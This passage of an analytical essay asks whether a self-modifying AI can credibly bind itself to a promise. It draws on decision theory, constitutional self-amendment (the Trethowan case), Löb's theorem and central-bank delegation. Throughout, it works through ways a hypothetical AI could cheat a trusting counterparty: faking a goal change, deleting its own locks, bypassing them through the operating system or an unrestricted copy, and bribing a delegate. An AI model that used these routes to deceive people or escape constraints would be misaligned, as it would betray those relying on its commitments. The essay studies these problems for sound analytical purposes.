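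The thumbtack maximiser need not worry about a veto of this kind, because it also wants U2 to last. But the old AI has no reason to protect U2 as strongly as U1. By U1, it would be best if the later AI could drop its interest in thumbtacks as soon as a better deal came along, so the old AI may add a provision that limits how firmly its later self can entrench its new goals. This makes it lose the thumbtack maximiser's trust. Miller and colleagues point out that a thumbtack maximiser will be wary of a partner whose fondness for thumbtacks the next change could easily erase. A provision that protects only U1 also shows the thumbtack maximiser that the AI was trying to serve U1 all along.

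Goal preservation therefore gives Alice some protection against the AI changing back, but less against it changing again to please someone else. Suppose the AI meets a trader, Bob, before Alice's reward is due. Bob can read the AI's utility function and deals only with agents that have no penalty for breaking promises. If dealing with Bob is worth 2, deleting the penalty and cheating Alice is worth 10 - 5 + 2 = 7 by the edited function, compared with 6 for keeping the promise. A penalty of 20 would prevent this, unless dealing with Bob were worth much more.

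### Keeping a plan that one is free to drop

The AI could also keep its goals and switch to a decision procedure that sticks to the best plan. Philosophers disagree about whether sticking to the plan is rational, but their examples involve people, who can't edit themselves, so the debate is about agents who remain free to abandon the plan.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives the best-known argument that it can't. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money.

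By the afternoon you will have the money or you won't, and drinking can't affect that. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Planning to form the intention and drop it later doesn't work, because someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't have it.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, your son suggests irreversible arrangements, such as signing away all your money to a political party you dislike if you don't drink the toxin. The contract forbids these, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention to drink. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention just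 by deciding to.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) defends the opposite view with a story adapted from David Hume. You and I are farmers who would each do better if we harvested together. My crops are ready next week and yours a week later. You will help me if you expect me to help you in return, but I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, and I don't care about you or my reputation. Once you have helped me, helping you would only leave me worse off, so you expect nothing from me and we both harvest alone. This is Alice's game, with me in the place of the AI.

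Gauthier answered that I should compare whole courses of action. In Alice's numbers, giving no assurance leads to 0, and giving a sincere assurance and keeping it leads to 6. Giving a sincere assurance and breaking it would lead to 10, but nobody can choose that as a plan, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. The best course I can choose is therefore to assure you and then help, and Gauthier held that this is sufficient reason to help you when the time comes.

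Gauthier imagined an objector who accepts all this at the start but says that reasons change in strength, so that when the time comes the burden of helping counts for more. He replied that if I can foresee this, I can't sincerely assure you now that I will help. Nor can I excuse myself later by saying that I did as well as a rational person could, because a rational person chooses among possible actions, and helping you was always possible.

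Kavka and Gauthier agree that an agent can't sincerely intend to do something it expects to have sufficient reason not to do. But Kavka kept the ordinary view of what the agent has reason to do tomorrow and concluded that it can't form the intention tonight, while Gauthier thought that forming the intention is rational and so revised that view. Edward McClennen defended a position close to Gauthier's, called resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan, without judging each step afresh. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticised Gauthier's and McClennen's answers to the puzzle and questioned the lessons Kavka drew from it.

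Even if Gauthier was right, his agent isn't bound by everything it announces. He held that it is never rational to act on an intention if doing so leaves the agent worse off than if it had never formed that intention. If the AI keeps its promise to Alice, it gets 6 instead of the 0 it would have got without the promise, so it should keep its word. But if it threatens her and she plays Mean anyway, punishing her leaves it worse off than if it had never made the threat, so it shouldn't punish her, and she can ignore the threat. Gauthier also allowed a rational agent to change its mind when its values change or the situation turns out significantly different from what it expected. Alice would need to know what the AI counts as significantly different.

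For an AI, whether following plans is rational may matter less than how the AI is designed. Engineers could presumably build an agent that follows plans, whether or not philosophers call it rational, and an AI with write access to itself could do what the contract forbids and act as its own hypnotist. Alice needs to know whether that agent would later rewrite itself to judge each step afresh. If it really chooses by comparing whole plans, it has a reason not to, because if it had planned to promise and then switch, Alice would have seen that in its code and played Mean.

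### Binding as an extra option or as willpower

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, pointed out that "binding" can mean either having extra options that take an agent straight to the end of a plan, as a lock would, or having the willpower to follow any plan it makes. Willpower is of no use to an agent that follows standard decision theory, on which it should choose the act with the highest expected value at each moment. The agent would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory even without willpower, and if it carried out a plan that conflicts with the theory, it would no longer be following the theory. Such an agent can gain only from the extra options.

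An agent that cannot bind itself can do very badly. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Whatever she does with the others, taking one more piece makes her better off, so she takes them all and ends with 1 - 10 = -9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would end with almost 1.

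Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that standard theory isn't at fault, and that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself. Meacham disagreed, because giving her a way to bind herself changes the problem. Showing that a theory would have done well in a different situation doesn't defend it, especially if other theories do well in this one.

He described one such theory, which he called cohesive decision theory. The agent works out which complete strategy looked best by its initial beliefs and values, then follows it. It acts as it would have bound itself to act, but it doesn't need binding, willpower or even an earlier plan. In Alice's game, the strategy of paying her if she plays Nice is worth 6 and not paying is worth 0, so the cohesive agent pays her without modifying itself.

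This theory has odd results of its own. Under it, a drinker who expects to give in at the bar would still go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. In one version, the agent always uses its initial values, so an AI that had changed its goals would still choose its strategy by the old ones. Meacham also gave a version that uses current values.

Meacham also asked whether a decision theory recommends itself, meaning that an agent who uses it would rank it among the best to use. He found that the two main standard theories sometimes fail this test, while his cohesive theories pass it for agents with stable values who expect to follow the theory. The test plays the same role for decision procedures that goal preservation plays for utility functions, because an agent that would choose its own procedure again has no reason to change it.

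### Agents that choose as if already committed

Cohesive decision theory resembles two theories that AI researchers have developed, mostly outside academic philosophy. An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure has an effect, including in the minds of people who predict it. Supporters say that such agents do not need separate commitments.

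Nearly everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts your choices, if you can, because the blackmailer would then leave you alone. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes committing now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. (LessWrong is the online forum where much of this work appeared.) Suppose a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict behaviour helps only those who will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. A traveller who has made this commitment gets the lift and then pays at the cash machine, though nobody could enforce the debt.

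Critics reply with a case in which the same disposition is fatal. A predictor, long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand of two boxes if it predicted that you would choose the right-hand one, and otherwise kept it empty. You can see the bomb. Choosing the right-hand box means a few hours of cleaning. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, because someone disposed to choose it would almost certainly have found it empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and for such a person this must be one of them. The philosopher William MacAskill regards the case as decisive against the theory. The essay accepts the recommendation but treats it as a matter of loyalty to one's past self, and says that whether a person could follow through is an empirical question.

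In Alice's game, an agent of this kind keeps its promise only if she can tell what sort of agent it is. Suppose she reads the AI correctly with probability r and plays Nice if she expects payment. An AI disposed to pay gets 6r on average, while one disposed to cheat gets 10(1 - r), since it profits only when she misreads it. Being disposed to pay is better when 6r > 10(1 - r), or r > 0.625. An updateless AI that expects Alice to be less accurate than this will cheat her, and will have been disposed to do so from the start.

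Two updateless agents can also do badly against each other. In the game of chicken, a driver gets 1 for winning, 0 if both swerve, -1 for swerving alone and -10 for a crash. A driver who is initially 95% sure that the other will swerve expects 0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45 from going straight and -0.05 from swerving, so going straight is the best policy. If both drivers start with this belief and choose their policies by it, they crash. A driver who took account of the oncoming car would swerve.

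An updateless agent can still learn, as defenders point out, because it can adopt a policy that responds to new information whenever such a policy looks best at the start. But which information it responds to still depends on its initial beliefs. In the game of Chicken, a driver known to swerve when the other goes straight invites the other to go straight, while a driver who ignores the other may crash. No policy is best for all initial beliefs, and two highly capable agents might start with different beliefs. An updateless agent can be relied on to follow its policy, but the policy may be a bad one, particularly if the agent settled on it too early.

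### What Alice has to know about the motive

An AI that judges by its new goals, or that follows whole plans, may therefore pay Alice even when nothing prevents it from keeping the reward. But she has to know that it has such a motive, and the old AI has a reason to mislead her, because its utility function values really changing at 6 and convincing her of a false change at 10. Miller and colleagues conclude that other agents will look for hard-to-fake evidence of a change.

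Even after Alice finds the penalty in the code, she has to believe that the edited function controls what the AI does, that the AI will use it to judge later changes, and that no planted mechanism or new party will replace it before her reward is due. If she gives each of these an independent 80% chance, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. She plays Mean because she needs a chance above 5/9, or about 0.56, even if the AI would have given her the reward. If the AI had put the reward out of its own reach, she would not have needed to know anything about its motives.

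## Can an agent bind itself not to unbind itself?

An AI that can't convince Alice of its motives could try to make its rewrite impossible to undo. The obvious way is to add a lock, a second edit that blocks changes to the first. But the AI wrote the lock, so it can also delete it:

1. The AI adds a penalty of 5 for breaking its promise to Alice. After she plays Nice, it can delete the penalty.
2. It adds a lock that blocks changes to the penalty. It can delete the lock and then the penalty.
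3. It adds another lock that blocks changes to the earlier lock. It can delete the new lock, then the old one, then the penalty.

An AI that tries to bind itself with locks faces a regress of commitment, because nothing protects the last lock it adds. However many it adds, it can remove them in reverse order.

Extra locks help if removing them lowers the AI's payoff. If removing each lock lowers it by 0.5, removing nine lowers it by 4.5, which is more than the 4 the AI would gain by cheating Alice. But an AI that has written a routine to delete one lock can run it nine times or nine million times, so removing a long chain of locks may lower its payoff little more than removing a single one.

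An AI whose goals have really changed does not want to change them back. The regress is therefore a problem only for an AI that kept its old goals, or that set up some way to restore them before they changed.

In the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws is not subject to them, because he can repeal any that trouble him. He doesn't even have to repeal them, since anyone who can be free whenever he likes is already free. Nobody can have a binding obligation to himself alone, because "he that can bind, can release". By the same reasoning, Alice should treat an AI that can delete its locks at will as an AI without locks.

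Hobbes assumed that people who bind themselves keep the power to release themselves. That is true of someone who makes a vow, but not of someone who throws away the key and then closes the padlock. So the regress stops if an agent can use its power over itself to give up part of that power. Legal theorists have argued for decades about whether a parliament can do this.

### Can a rule for changing rules change itself?

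Most constitutions contain a clause that sets out how to amend them. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1990) asked whether lawmakers can use such a clause to change the clause itself. His chapter *The Dilemma* describes a problem with either answer. If lawmakers can't, either the clause is permanent or they need a higher rule to change it, a still higher rule to change that one, and so on without end. If they can, the clause authorises its own replacement, which looks like a contradiction.

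The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross thought it was a contradiction for an amending clause to amend itself, and Suber sets out his argument in *Self-Application*. Suppose a constitution says that an amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of parliament vote for it, and two thirds then vote to raise the requirement to three quarters. Written as an argument, the change has the premise that a two-thirds vote is enough and the conclusion that it isn't. Ross held that no amending clause can lawfully amend itself in this way. To explain how countries nevertheless change these clauses, he proposed an unwritten higher rule that nobody can change. Under this rule, people must obey the existing authority until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on.

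Suber agreed that the contradiction was real but denied that it made such changes unlawful. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, he reported that 47 American states had amended the amending clauses of their constitutions, and he knew of no American court that had struck down such a change on logical grounds. He also saw no good reason to believe in Ross's higher rule, since the only argument for it was that it avoided the contradiction.

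A program that overwrites itself raises no such puzzle, because the computer runs whatever code it now holds and doesn't have to derive the new code from the old. But Ross's higher rule has a counterpart in computing. An AI may be able to edit its programs but not the layer beneath them that determines which program runs next.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart tried to remove the contradiction by separating two powers that a supreme lawmaker might have. A lawmaker with continuing power can always make or repeal any law, so it can't limit itself. A lawmaker with self-embracing power can limit itself permanently, but only once, because afterwards its power is no longer unlimited. Hart thought the facts about a particular legal system settle which power its parliament has. English lawyers have long held that Parliament cannot pass a law that a later one cannot repeal, which implies continuing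 power. An AI could bind itself to Alice by editing its own code only if its power over that code were self-embracing, and the edit would end that power.

In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber argued that Hart's distinction between continuing and self-embracing power doesn't remove the contradiction. Calling a power self-embracing permits it to limit itself, but the limit is still inconsistent with the power that created it. Continuing power also leads to a contradiction. If lawmakers use an amending clause to add a referendum as a new way of amending the constitution, the new clause permits what the old one ruled out.

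Suber's other objection matters more for commitments. Laws have force because people accept them, and no generation controls what the next will accept. A rule that everyone now regards as permanent may later turn out to be changeable, so no lawmaker can be sure that it has limited itself for good. Suber made an exception that fits computers better than countries. If a rule's force came only from set procedures, whatever people thought of it, a self-embracing power could limit itself permanently. A running program comes close to this, since the computer keeps applying a rule even if nobody still agrees with it. But people's acceptance matters again when someone can replace the program.

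### The parliament that locked its own lock

The Australian state of New South Wales tested these ideas in court. Its parliament had two houses, an elected Assembly and a Legislative Council whose members the Governor appointed for life. The original constitution of 1855 required special majorities for some changes to the houses, but a simple majority could repeal that requirement. Lord John Russell, the British minister who sent the constitution to the colony, pointed this out, and the colony's parliament repealed the requirement in 1857. Queensland copied the special majorities and then removed them in the same way in 1871 and 1908, as Loveland (2023) recounts in *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment*.

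By the 1920s the Labour Party wanted to abolish the Council. In 1926 the Labour premier, Jack Lang, persuaded the Governor to appoint enough new Labour members to abolish it, but several of them deserted the party and the bill failed. Labour lost the 1927 election. Thomas Bavin's conservative government expected Lang to win in 1930 and try again, so it had Parliament pass the *Constitution (Legislative Council) Amendment Act* (1929), which added section 7A to the New South Wales constitution.

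Under section 7A, a bill to abolish the Council could not go to the Governor for approval until both houses had passed it, at least two months had gone by, and a majority of those voting in a referendum had approved it. Sub-section 6 applied the same procedure to any bill to repeal or amend section 7A, which closed the gap that had made the earlier protections useless. Sir John Peden, a law professor who was also president of the Council, seems to have written most of the section.

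Hardly anyone expected section 7A to work. Bavin told parliament that it couldn't bind future parliaments, and Peden doubted that a court would uphold the section. Lang called the bill "so much waste paper" because parliament could always repeal its own acts. After winning 55 of the Assembly's 90 seats in 1930, his government promoted one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council. The Council passed both because the opposition wanted the courts to decide whether section 7A was binding. Neither bill went to a referendum.

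Arthur Trethowan and another member of the Council sued to stop its president, Peden, from presenting the bills to the Governor. The state's Supreme Court ruled for them, four judges to one. The High Court of Australia upheld that decision by three votes to two in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1931). Lang's government appealed to the Privy Council in London, which also upheld the decision in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1932). By then the Governor had dismissed Lang as premier.

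The winning argument rested on section 5 of the Colonial Laws Validity Act, which the British Parliament had passed in 1865, and not on any general principle that a parliament can bind itself. Section 5 gave colonial legislatures full power to make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they passed those laws in the "manner and form" that the laws then in force required. Section 7A was a law in force, and it required a referendum for its own repeal. A repeal without a referendum would therefore have gone beyond the powers granted by the British act, which New South Wales could not change.

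The argument depended on sub-section 6. Lang's own barrister told the High Court that section 7A would have been valid without it, because parliament could then have altered the section whenever it liked. Justice Dixon, who voted to uphold the lock, said that a legislature whose power over itself remains intact can always repeal its own restraints, or simply pass a law that conflicts with them. He found a limited exception in the British act, which let a legislature dictate how its successors must make a law but not make the constitution any more rigid than that. New South Wales therefore could not have forbidden repeal outright.

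Chief Justice Gavan Duffy, who dissented, reasoned much as Hobbes had. He argued that parliament still had in 1930 the power it had used to introduce the referendum in 1929, and that this power extended equally to removing it. He accepted that the result might have been different if parliament had set up a new authority to take its place for this purpose. Justice Rich thought that parliament had done so by making the voters part of the legislature whenever someone proposed to repeal section 7A, so that the body that could repeal the section was no longer the body that had enacted it.

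Section 7A depended on the courts, which ruled that the British act limited what the state's parliament could do and ordered Peden not to hand over the bills. Loveland points out that the section did not name anyone to enforce it, so Trethowan had to use a general law that let courts grant injunctions. If nobody had sued, or if the officials had ignored the order, the Council might have disappeared in 1931 despite sub-section 6.

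The lock still allowed changes that voters approved. In 1933, after a narrow majority voted for the change in a referendum, a new government replaced the appointed Council with a 60-member body chosen by members of the two houses. In 1961 voters rejected another Labour attempt at abolition. Loveland also notes, as Labour had complained in 1929, that parliament installed the lock by ordinary majorities, but removing it took a referendum as well. That may have been unfair to Labour, but a commitment is most useful when it is easy to make and hard to undo.

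### The same lock in a program

Suppose an AI keeps its rules in a file called the rulebook. It changes them through a program called the editor, which checks each proposed change against the rulebook before making it. Rule 1 requires the AI to pay Alice if she plays Nice. Rule 2, the lock, makes the editor reject changes to rule 1. The lock is self-covering if it also makes the editor reject changes to rule 2, and uncovered if it does not.

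| What the AI tries | Uncovered lock | Self-covering lock |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rule 1 through the editor | Fails | Fails |
| Delete rule 2 and then rule 1 through the editor | Succeeds | Fails |
| Add a rule 3 that overrides rule 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Replace the editor with one that doesn't check the rulebook | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Write to the file with a different program | Succeeds | Succeeds |

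The uncovered lock can itself be repealed, as New South Wales showed in 1857. The self-covering lock ends the regress inside the rulebook with a single line. The editor consults rule 2 before changing rule 2, so no rule 3 is needed to protect it.

The AI can still add a rule that overrides rule 1, just as a legislature, Dixon warns, can pass a conflicting law without repealing the old one. Better wording solves this, for example by telling the editor to reject every change to the rulebook, including additions.

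No wording helps against the last two attempts, because neither involves an editor that reads rule 2. The AI could protect the editor and the file with a lock in the operating system, the software that controls access to files. But if the AI controls the operating system, it can remove that lock too. The same problem arises with the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, and then with the chips. But a machine has only a few layers, while an AI can keep adding locks to a file forever. The regress ends at the first layer the AI can't change, which is why physical locks matter.

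For New South Wales, that layer was the British act. The lock bound the state's parliament, but the British Parliament could have changed the act. Similarly, whoever controls the lowest layer of the AI's machine can release the AI, so Alice has to ask who that is and whether they would gain by releasing it.

If the AI controls every layer, a self-covering rule only makes it take a few extra steps. Justice McTiernan, the other dissenting judge in the Trethowan case, quoted the jurist James Bryce's similar point about a law that declares itself unchangeable. Bryce thought such a law adds a stage to its own repeal and draws public attention to the repeal, which some might think worth having. The AI's extra steps help Alice only if somebody is watching for them and can act in time.

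Ordinary computing already has something like Hart's self-embracing power, a power that can be used to reduce itself. Linux lets a running program permanently give up certain permissions, and the operating system enforces the restriction. But if an AI restricted this way can get another program to start a fresh copy of it without the restriction, the copy has all the old permissions.

### Can an agent prove that its rewritten self reasons soundly?

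An AI that sincerely wants to bind itself may also want proof that its rewritten self will act as intended. This problem of what the AI can know about the new version is separate from the regress, which concerns what the AI can undo.

The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, so trusting it means accepting, for any sentence A, that if the system proves A, then A is true. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this about A only when it can already prove A itself. Such a system therefore can't prove in general that it is sound. Kurt Gödel had already shown that it can't prove its own consistency, which is the special case where A is a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

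Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may take some action only after it has proved a particular sentence. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system to search for a proof. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine knows that the sentence is provable, but it needs to know that the sentence is true, and Löb's theorem blocks the step from one to the other. The machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The same problem arises without an assistant if the machine finds a short argument that a proof exists but the proof is too long for it to write out.

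A designer could tell the machine to treat "this sentence is provable" as permission to act. That handles both of these cases but not every case. The machine might prove that the sentence is either true or provable without proving which. Proving either one would be enough for it to act, but it has proved neither, so it still has no permission.

Weaver adapted most of these cases from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who studied tiling agents, meaning agents that build successors of the same design. Suppose the AI will hand control only to a successor whose actions it can prove to be good, and the successor will take any action that it proves to be good. The AI then has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. It can't do this if the successor uses the AI's own formal system, but it can for some weaker systems. So the successor has to use a weaker system, its own successor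 a weaker one still, and so on. If the AI starts ten steps above the weakest useful system, there can be ten successors in a row, but the tenth can't approve another.

An agent that relies only on proofs of this type therefore cannot always predict how a change will affect its behaviour, but the goal-preservation theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that it can.

Löb's theorem does not prevent an AI from proving particular facts about a rewritten program, such as "If Alice plays Nice, this program sends the reward" or "this editor rejects every change to rules 1 and 2". The AI may be able to prove such claims by going through the code, without assuming that anyone's reasoning is sound. It can therefore avoid the problem by handing control to a simple program with a fixed instruction to pay, but not by handing control to an equally capable reasoner that decides for itself. The theorem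 limits only what can be proved, so Alice might still get well-founded confidence from the AI's record or a thorough test.

Weaver offers a way around part of the limit. He adds to the formal system a notion of "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the system has no general rule for inferring that an assertible sentence is true. Weaver also proved that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one proves no false sentence of arithmetic. An AI could then approve a successor that reasons the same way, because the successor's conclusions will be assertible. But its designers would have to decide that assertible conclusions are good enough to act on.

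The LessWrong essay *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that judging one's own successor and judging a stranger are the same problem. In both cases an agent has to predict another agent that may be as complex as itself, so a good theory of cooperation between AIs should also explain how one AI can safely rewrite itself. A reader replied that the cases differ because an AI that builds its successor inside a test environment knows the code is genuine, while a stranger can hand over fake code. The AI is a stranger to Alice, so even if it has proved to itself that the new program pays, it may not have proved to her that it will run that program.

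### Promises that wait for each other

Game theorists also use "regress" for a problem with conditional commitments. Suppose the AI commits to pay if Alice has committed to play Nice, and Alice commits to play Nice if the AI has committed to pay. What the AI will do depends on what Alice has committed to, which depends on what the AI has committed to, and so on. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) how to define conditional commitments for two players without this circularity. With suitable commitments, the players can reach much the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's programs that read each other. As with those programs, the players can't withdraw their commitments, so the result doesn't help an AI that can delete its promise after Alice has played Nice.

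## Does handing control to a delegate or successor solve the problem?

If Alice can't trust the AI with her reward, the AI could put someone else in charge of it. Suppose it appoints a delegate who hates breaking promises. Alice expects the delegate to give her the reward, so she plays Nice. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means appointing an agent whose motives differ from your own to influence other people's choices.

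In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observes, for example, that a victim may doubt an extortionist would carry out a threat that has already failed, but has less reason to doubt it if the man who collects the money is a known sadist. Later theorists applied the idea to firms. Owners can gain by paying managers for sales as well as profits, because rivals may cut their own production when they face a manager with a strong incentive to sell.

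But whoever appoints a delegate may also be able to dismiss him. If dismissing him lowers the AI's payoff by 1, the AI will do it as soon as Alice has played Nice, since keeping the reward raises its payoff by 4. Economists have debated since the 1990s whether this objection undermines the case for independent central banks, the best-known use of delegation.

### A government and its central bank

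Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. A government can then raise output for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected, because this makes labour cheaper in real terms. People foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of problem in 1977. It has the same structure as Alice's game, with the public in her place. One popular remedy is to hand monetary policy to an independent central bank under a contract that penalises it for inflation.

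McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that a government that cannot commit itself to a policy cannot commit itself to a contract either, since it can rewrite the contract. Such contracts "merely relocate" the problem. He also thought that a central bank need not give in to the temptation to inflate, even when nothing binds it.

Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, two of the economists who had proposed such contracts, replied that the cost of changing the institution has to be high only while existing wage agreements last. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, quotes this reply and notes that most work on delegation had assumed that such a cost existed. The AI's reversal cost in Alice's game is also assumed.

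Jensen (1997), in an article also titled *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the cost into a model. Each period, the government announces a penalty for the bank, people form their expectations of inflation, the government sets the penalty that will actually apply, and the bank chooses inflation. With the model's other weights set to 1, the government and the bank try to minimise these losses:

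government's loss = π² + (y - 1)² + φ(f - a)²

bank's loss = π² + (y - 1)² + 2fπ

π is inflation, and y is output above its normal level, which equals actual minus expected inflation. The announced penalty is a, and the penalty that applies is f. φ measures how much the government loses by departing from its announcement. Jensen calls these losses reappointment costs.

Without delegation, people expect inflation of 1 and get it. Output doesn't rise, and the government's loss is 1 + 1 = 2. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, its loss would be 1. A penalty of 1 on the bank would achieve this if people believed it would stay in place. But once they expect zero inflation, the government would do better to drop the penalty. If dropping it adds nothing to the government's loss, inflation rises to 0.5 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.5. People foresee this, so inflation goes back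 to 1, as McCallum argued.

When φ is 1, the government does best by announcing a penalty of 1.2 and applying 0.8. People anticipate this, so they expect inflation of 0.2 and get 0.2, and the government's loss is 1.2. Delegation has removed most of the inflation. Raising φ to 10 would cut inflation to about 0.02, but no finite φ would bring it to zero.

That last result differs from the condition c > g, under which a large enough reversal cost makes a commitment hold completely, because Jensen assumed that the cost grows with the square of the change. A very small change then has almost no cost, so the government always makes one. Rotondi mentions an alternative in which any change carries a fixed cost. If that cost is above 0.5, the temptation in this example, the government leaves the penalty unchanged and inflation stays at zero. A delegate therefore protects Alice best if even a slight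 change to its instructions has a high cost, because otherwise the AI can reduce her reward a little at a time.

### Can a partial lock weaken a reputation?

Jensen's more surprising result concerns a government that plays this game repeatedly. Suppose people trust the government until it cheats, then expect the worst for one period. The government stays honest if it cares enough about the next period. The figures below again use φ = 1.

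| Arrangement | Gain from cheating once | Loss next period from lost trust | Weight on the next period needed to stay honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Announce a penalty of 1 and apply it | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Announce a penalty of 1.4 and apply 1 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

A weight of 0.5 means the government counts a loss next period as half as bad as the same loss today. With the penalty announced and applied at 1, delegation makes honesty harder to sustain. It cuts the gain from cheating to a third, but it cuts the harm from lost trust to a fifth, because a distrusted government can now fall back on its imperfect contract. An AI with a half-effective lock could be in the same position. Since people would still deal with it after it cheated, it would have less reason to protect its reputation.

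Driffill and Rotondi proposed the scheme in the last row in a working paper, *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, and then in a comment on Jensen's article (2006). The government announces a harsher penalty than it intends to apply, and everyone knows this. Applying 1 after announcing 1.4 adds 0.16 to its loss in every period, raising it from 1 to 1.16. But because the government has already departed from its announcement, each further step away adds more to its loss than the first would have. It then gains so little from cheating that even a rather impatient government does not cheat. Driffill and Rotondi's appendix shows that the weight needed is always lower under this scheme than without delegation.

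So delegation does more than relocate the problem in this model, but only if the government plays repeatedly and the public watches closely. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, disagreed. He argued that a government following its own incentives would never choose the ideal contract, but would choose one that brings back the inflation it was tempted to create. He concluded that making the contract hard to change only postpones the problem, unless the government's aversion to changing it is infinite.

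In an earlier paper, Rotondi examined the delegate's own reputation. A far-sighted central banker may want people to believe his promises whatever the government does, and this makes it less useful for the government to change his contract. This helps Alice only if the delegate has a future of its own to protect, which a copy that the AI plans to delete next week does not have.

A government could also get around a contract by leaving its public terms alone and secretly compensating the central banker for the penalty. Ali al-Nowaihi, Paul Levine and Berthold Herrendorf argued in the 1990s that delegation helps when the public can't monitor policy well but can see the terms of the delegation. Jensen replied that this assumes the terms can't be changed secretly, and Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff made a similar point.

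The AI could do this too. Once Alice has played Nice, it would pay the delegate up to 4 to let it break its promise. A delegate who works for a wage and doesn't care about the promise might accept 1. A delegate who values keeping the promise at 5 will refuse any offer the AI would want to make. Delegation may therefore work, but only if the smallest bribe the delegate would accept exceeds the AI's gain from breaking the promise, and Alice knows roughly how large that bribe is.

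### What else a delegate is good for

Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, grants McCallum's premise. In Perino's model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project but would rather not pay once the project is done. It can make the promise credible by writing it into law at a cost of c, and breaking it later costs c again. The government can use the same legal process, at the same cost, to protect either a fixed payment or the authority of an official who decides the payment. If the best payment never varies, the official adds nothing, and McCallum is right.

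Suppose instead that the government learns only later what the project is worth. If each unit of payment costs it 1, then spending 40 on legislation makes any payment up to 40 credible. A fixed rule pays the firm 40 even for a nearly useless project. An official who isn't tempted to cheat can pay 10 for a poor project and 40 for a good one. The firm learns the project's value before it starts work, so it doesn't waste effort on a poor one. Since the large payments now go only to good projects, stronger legal protection is worth more, and the government spends more on it, even though delegation itself doesn't strengthen the law.

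Alice's AI faces a similar choice if its promise leaves open what counts as Nice. If the AI decides this itself, it will be tempted to decide against her. A delegate with nothing to gain can decide instead without making the promise less believable.

Other replies to McCallum focus on what makes it hard to take power back. Perino cites work by Peter Moser, and by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, who found that delegation is more credible when changing it requires the agreement of several bodies with different interests. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argued that political institutions can slow such a change, make it less rewarding or rule it out. Their example of a credible delegation is the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on a treaty that no single member state can amend.

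Most central banks have weaker protection. Bodea and Garriga (2022), in *Central bank independence in Latin America*, point out that a bank's independence usually comes from ordinary legislation, which can also end it. They counted 13 clear reversals in Latin America between 1970 and 2019. Most were small changes, often made so that governments could borrow from the bank on easier terms. They think reversal always carries some penalty, since lenders and international institutions have come to expect independence. This looks much like Jensen's model, where the penalty is larger for larger changes.

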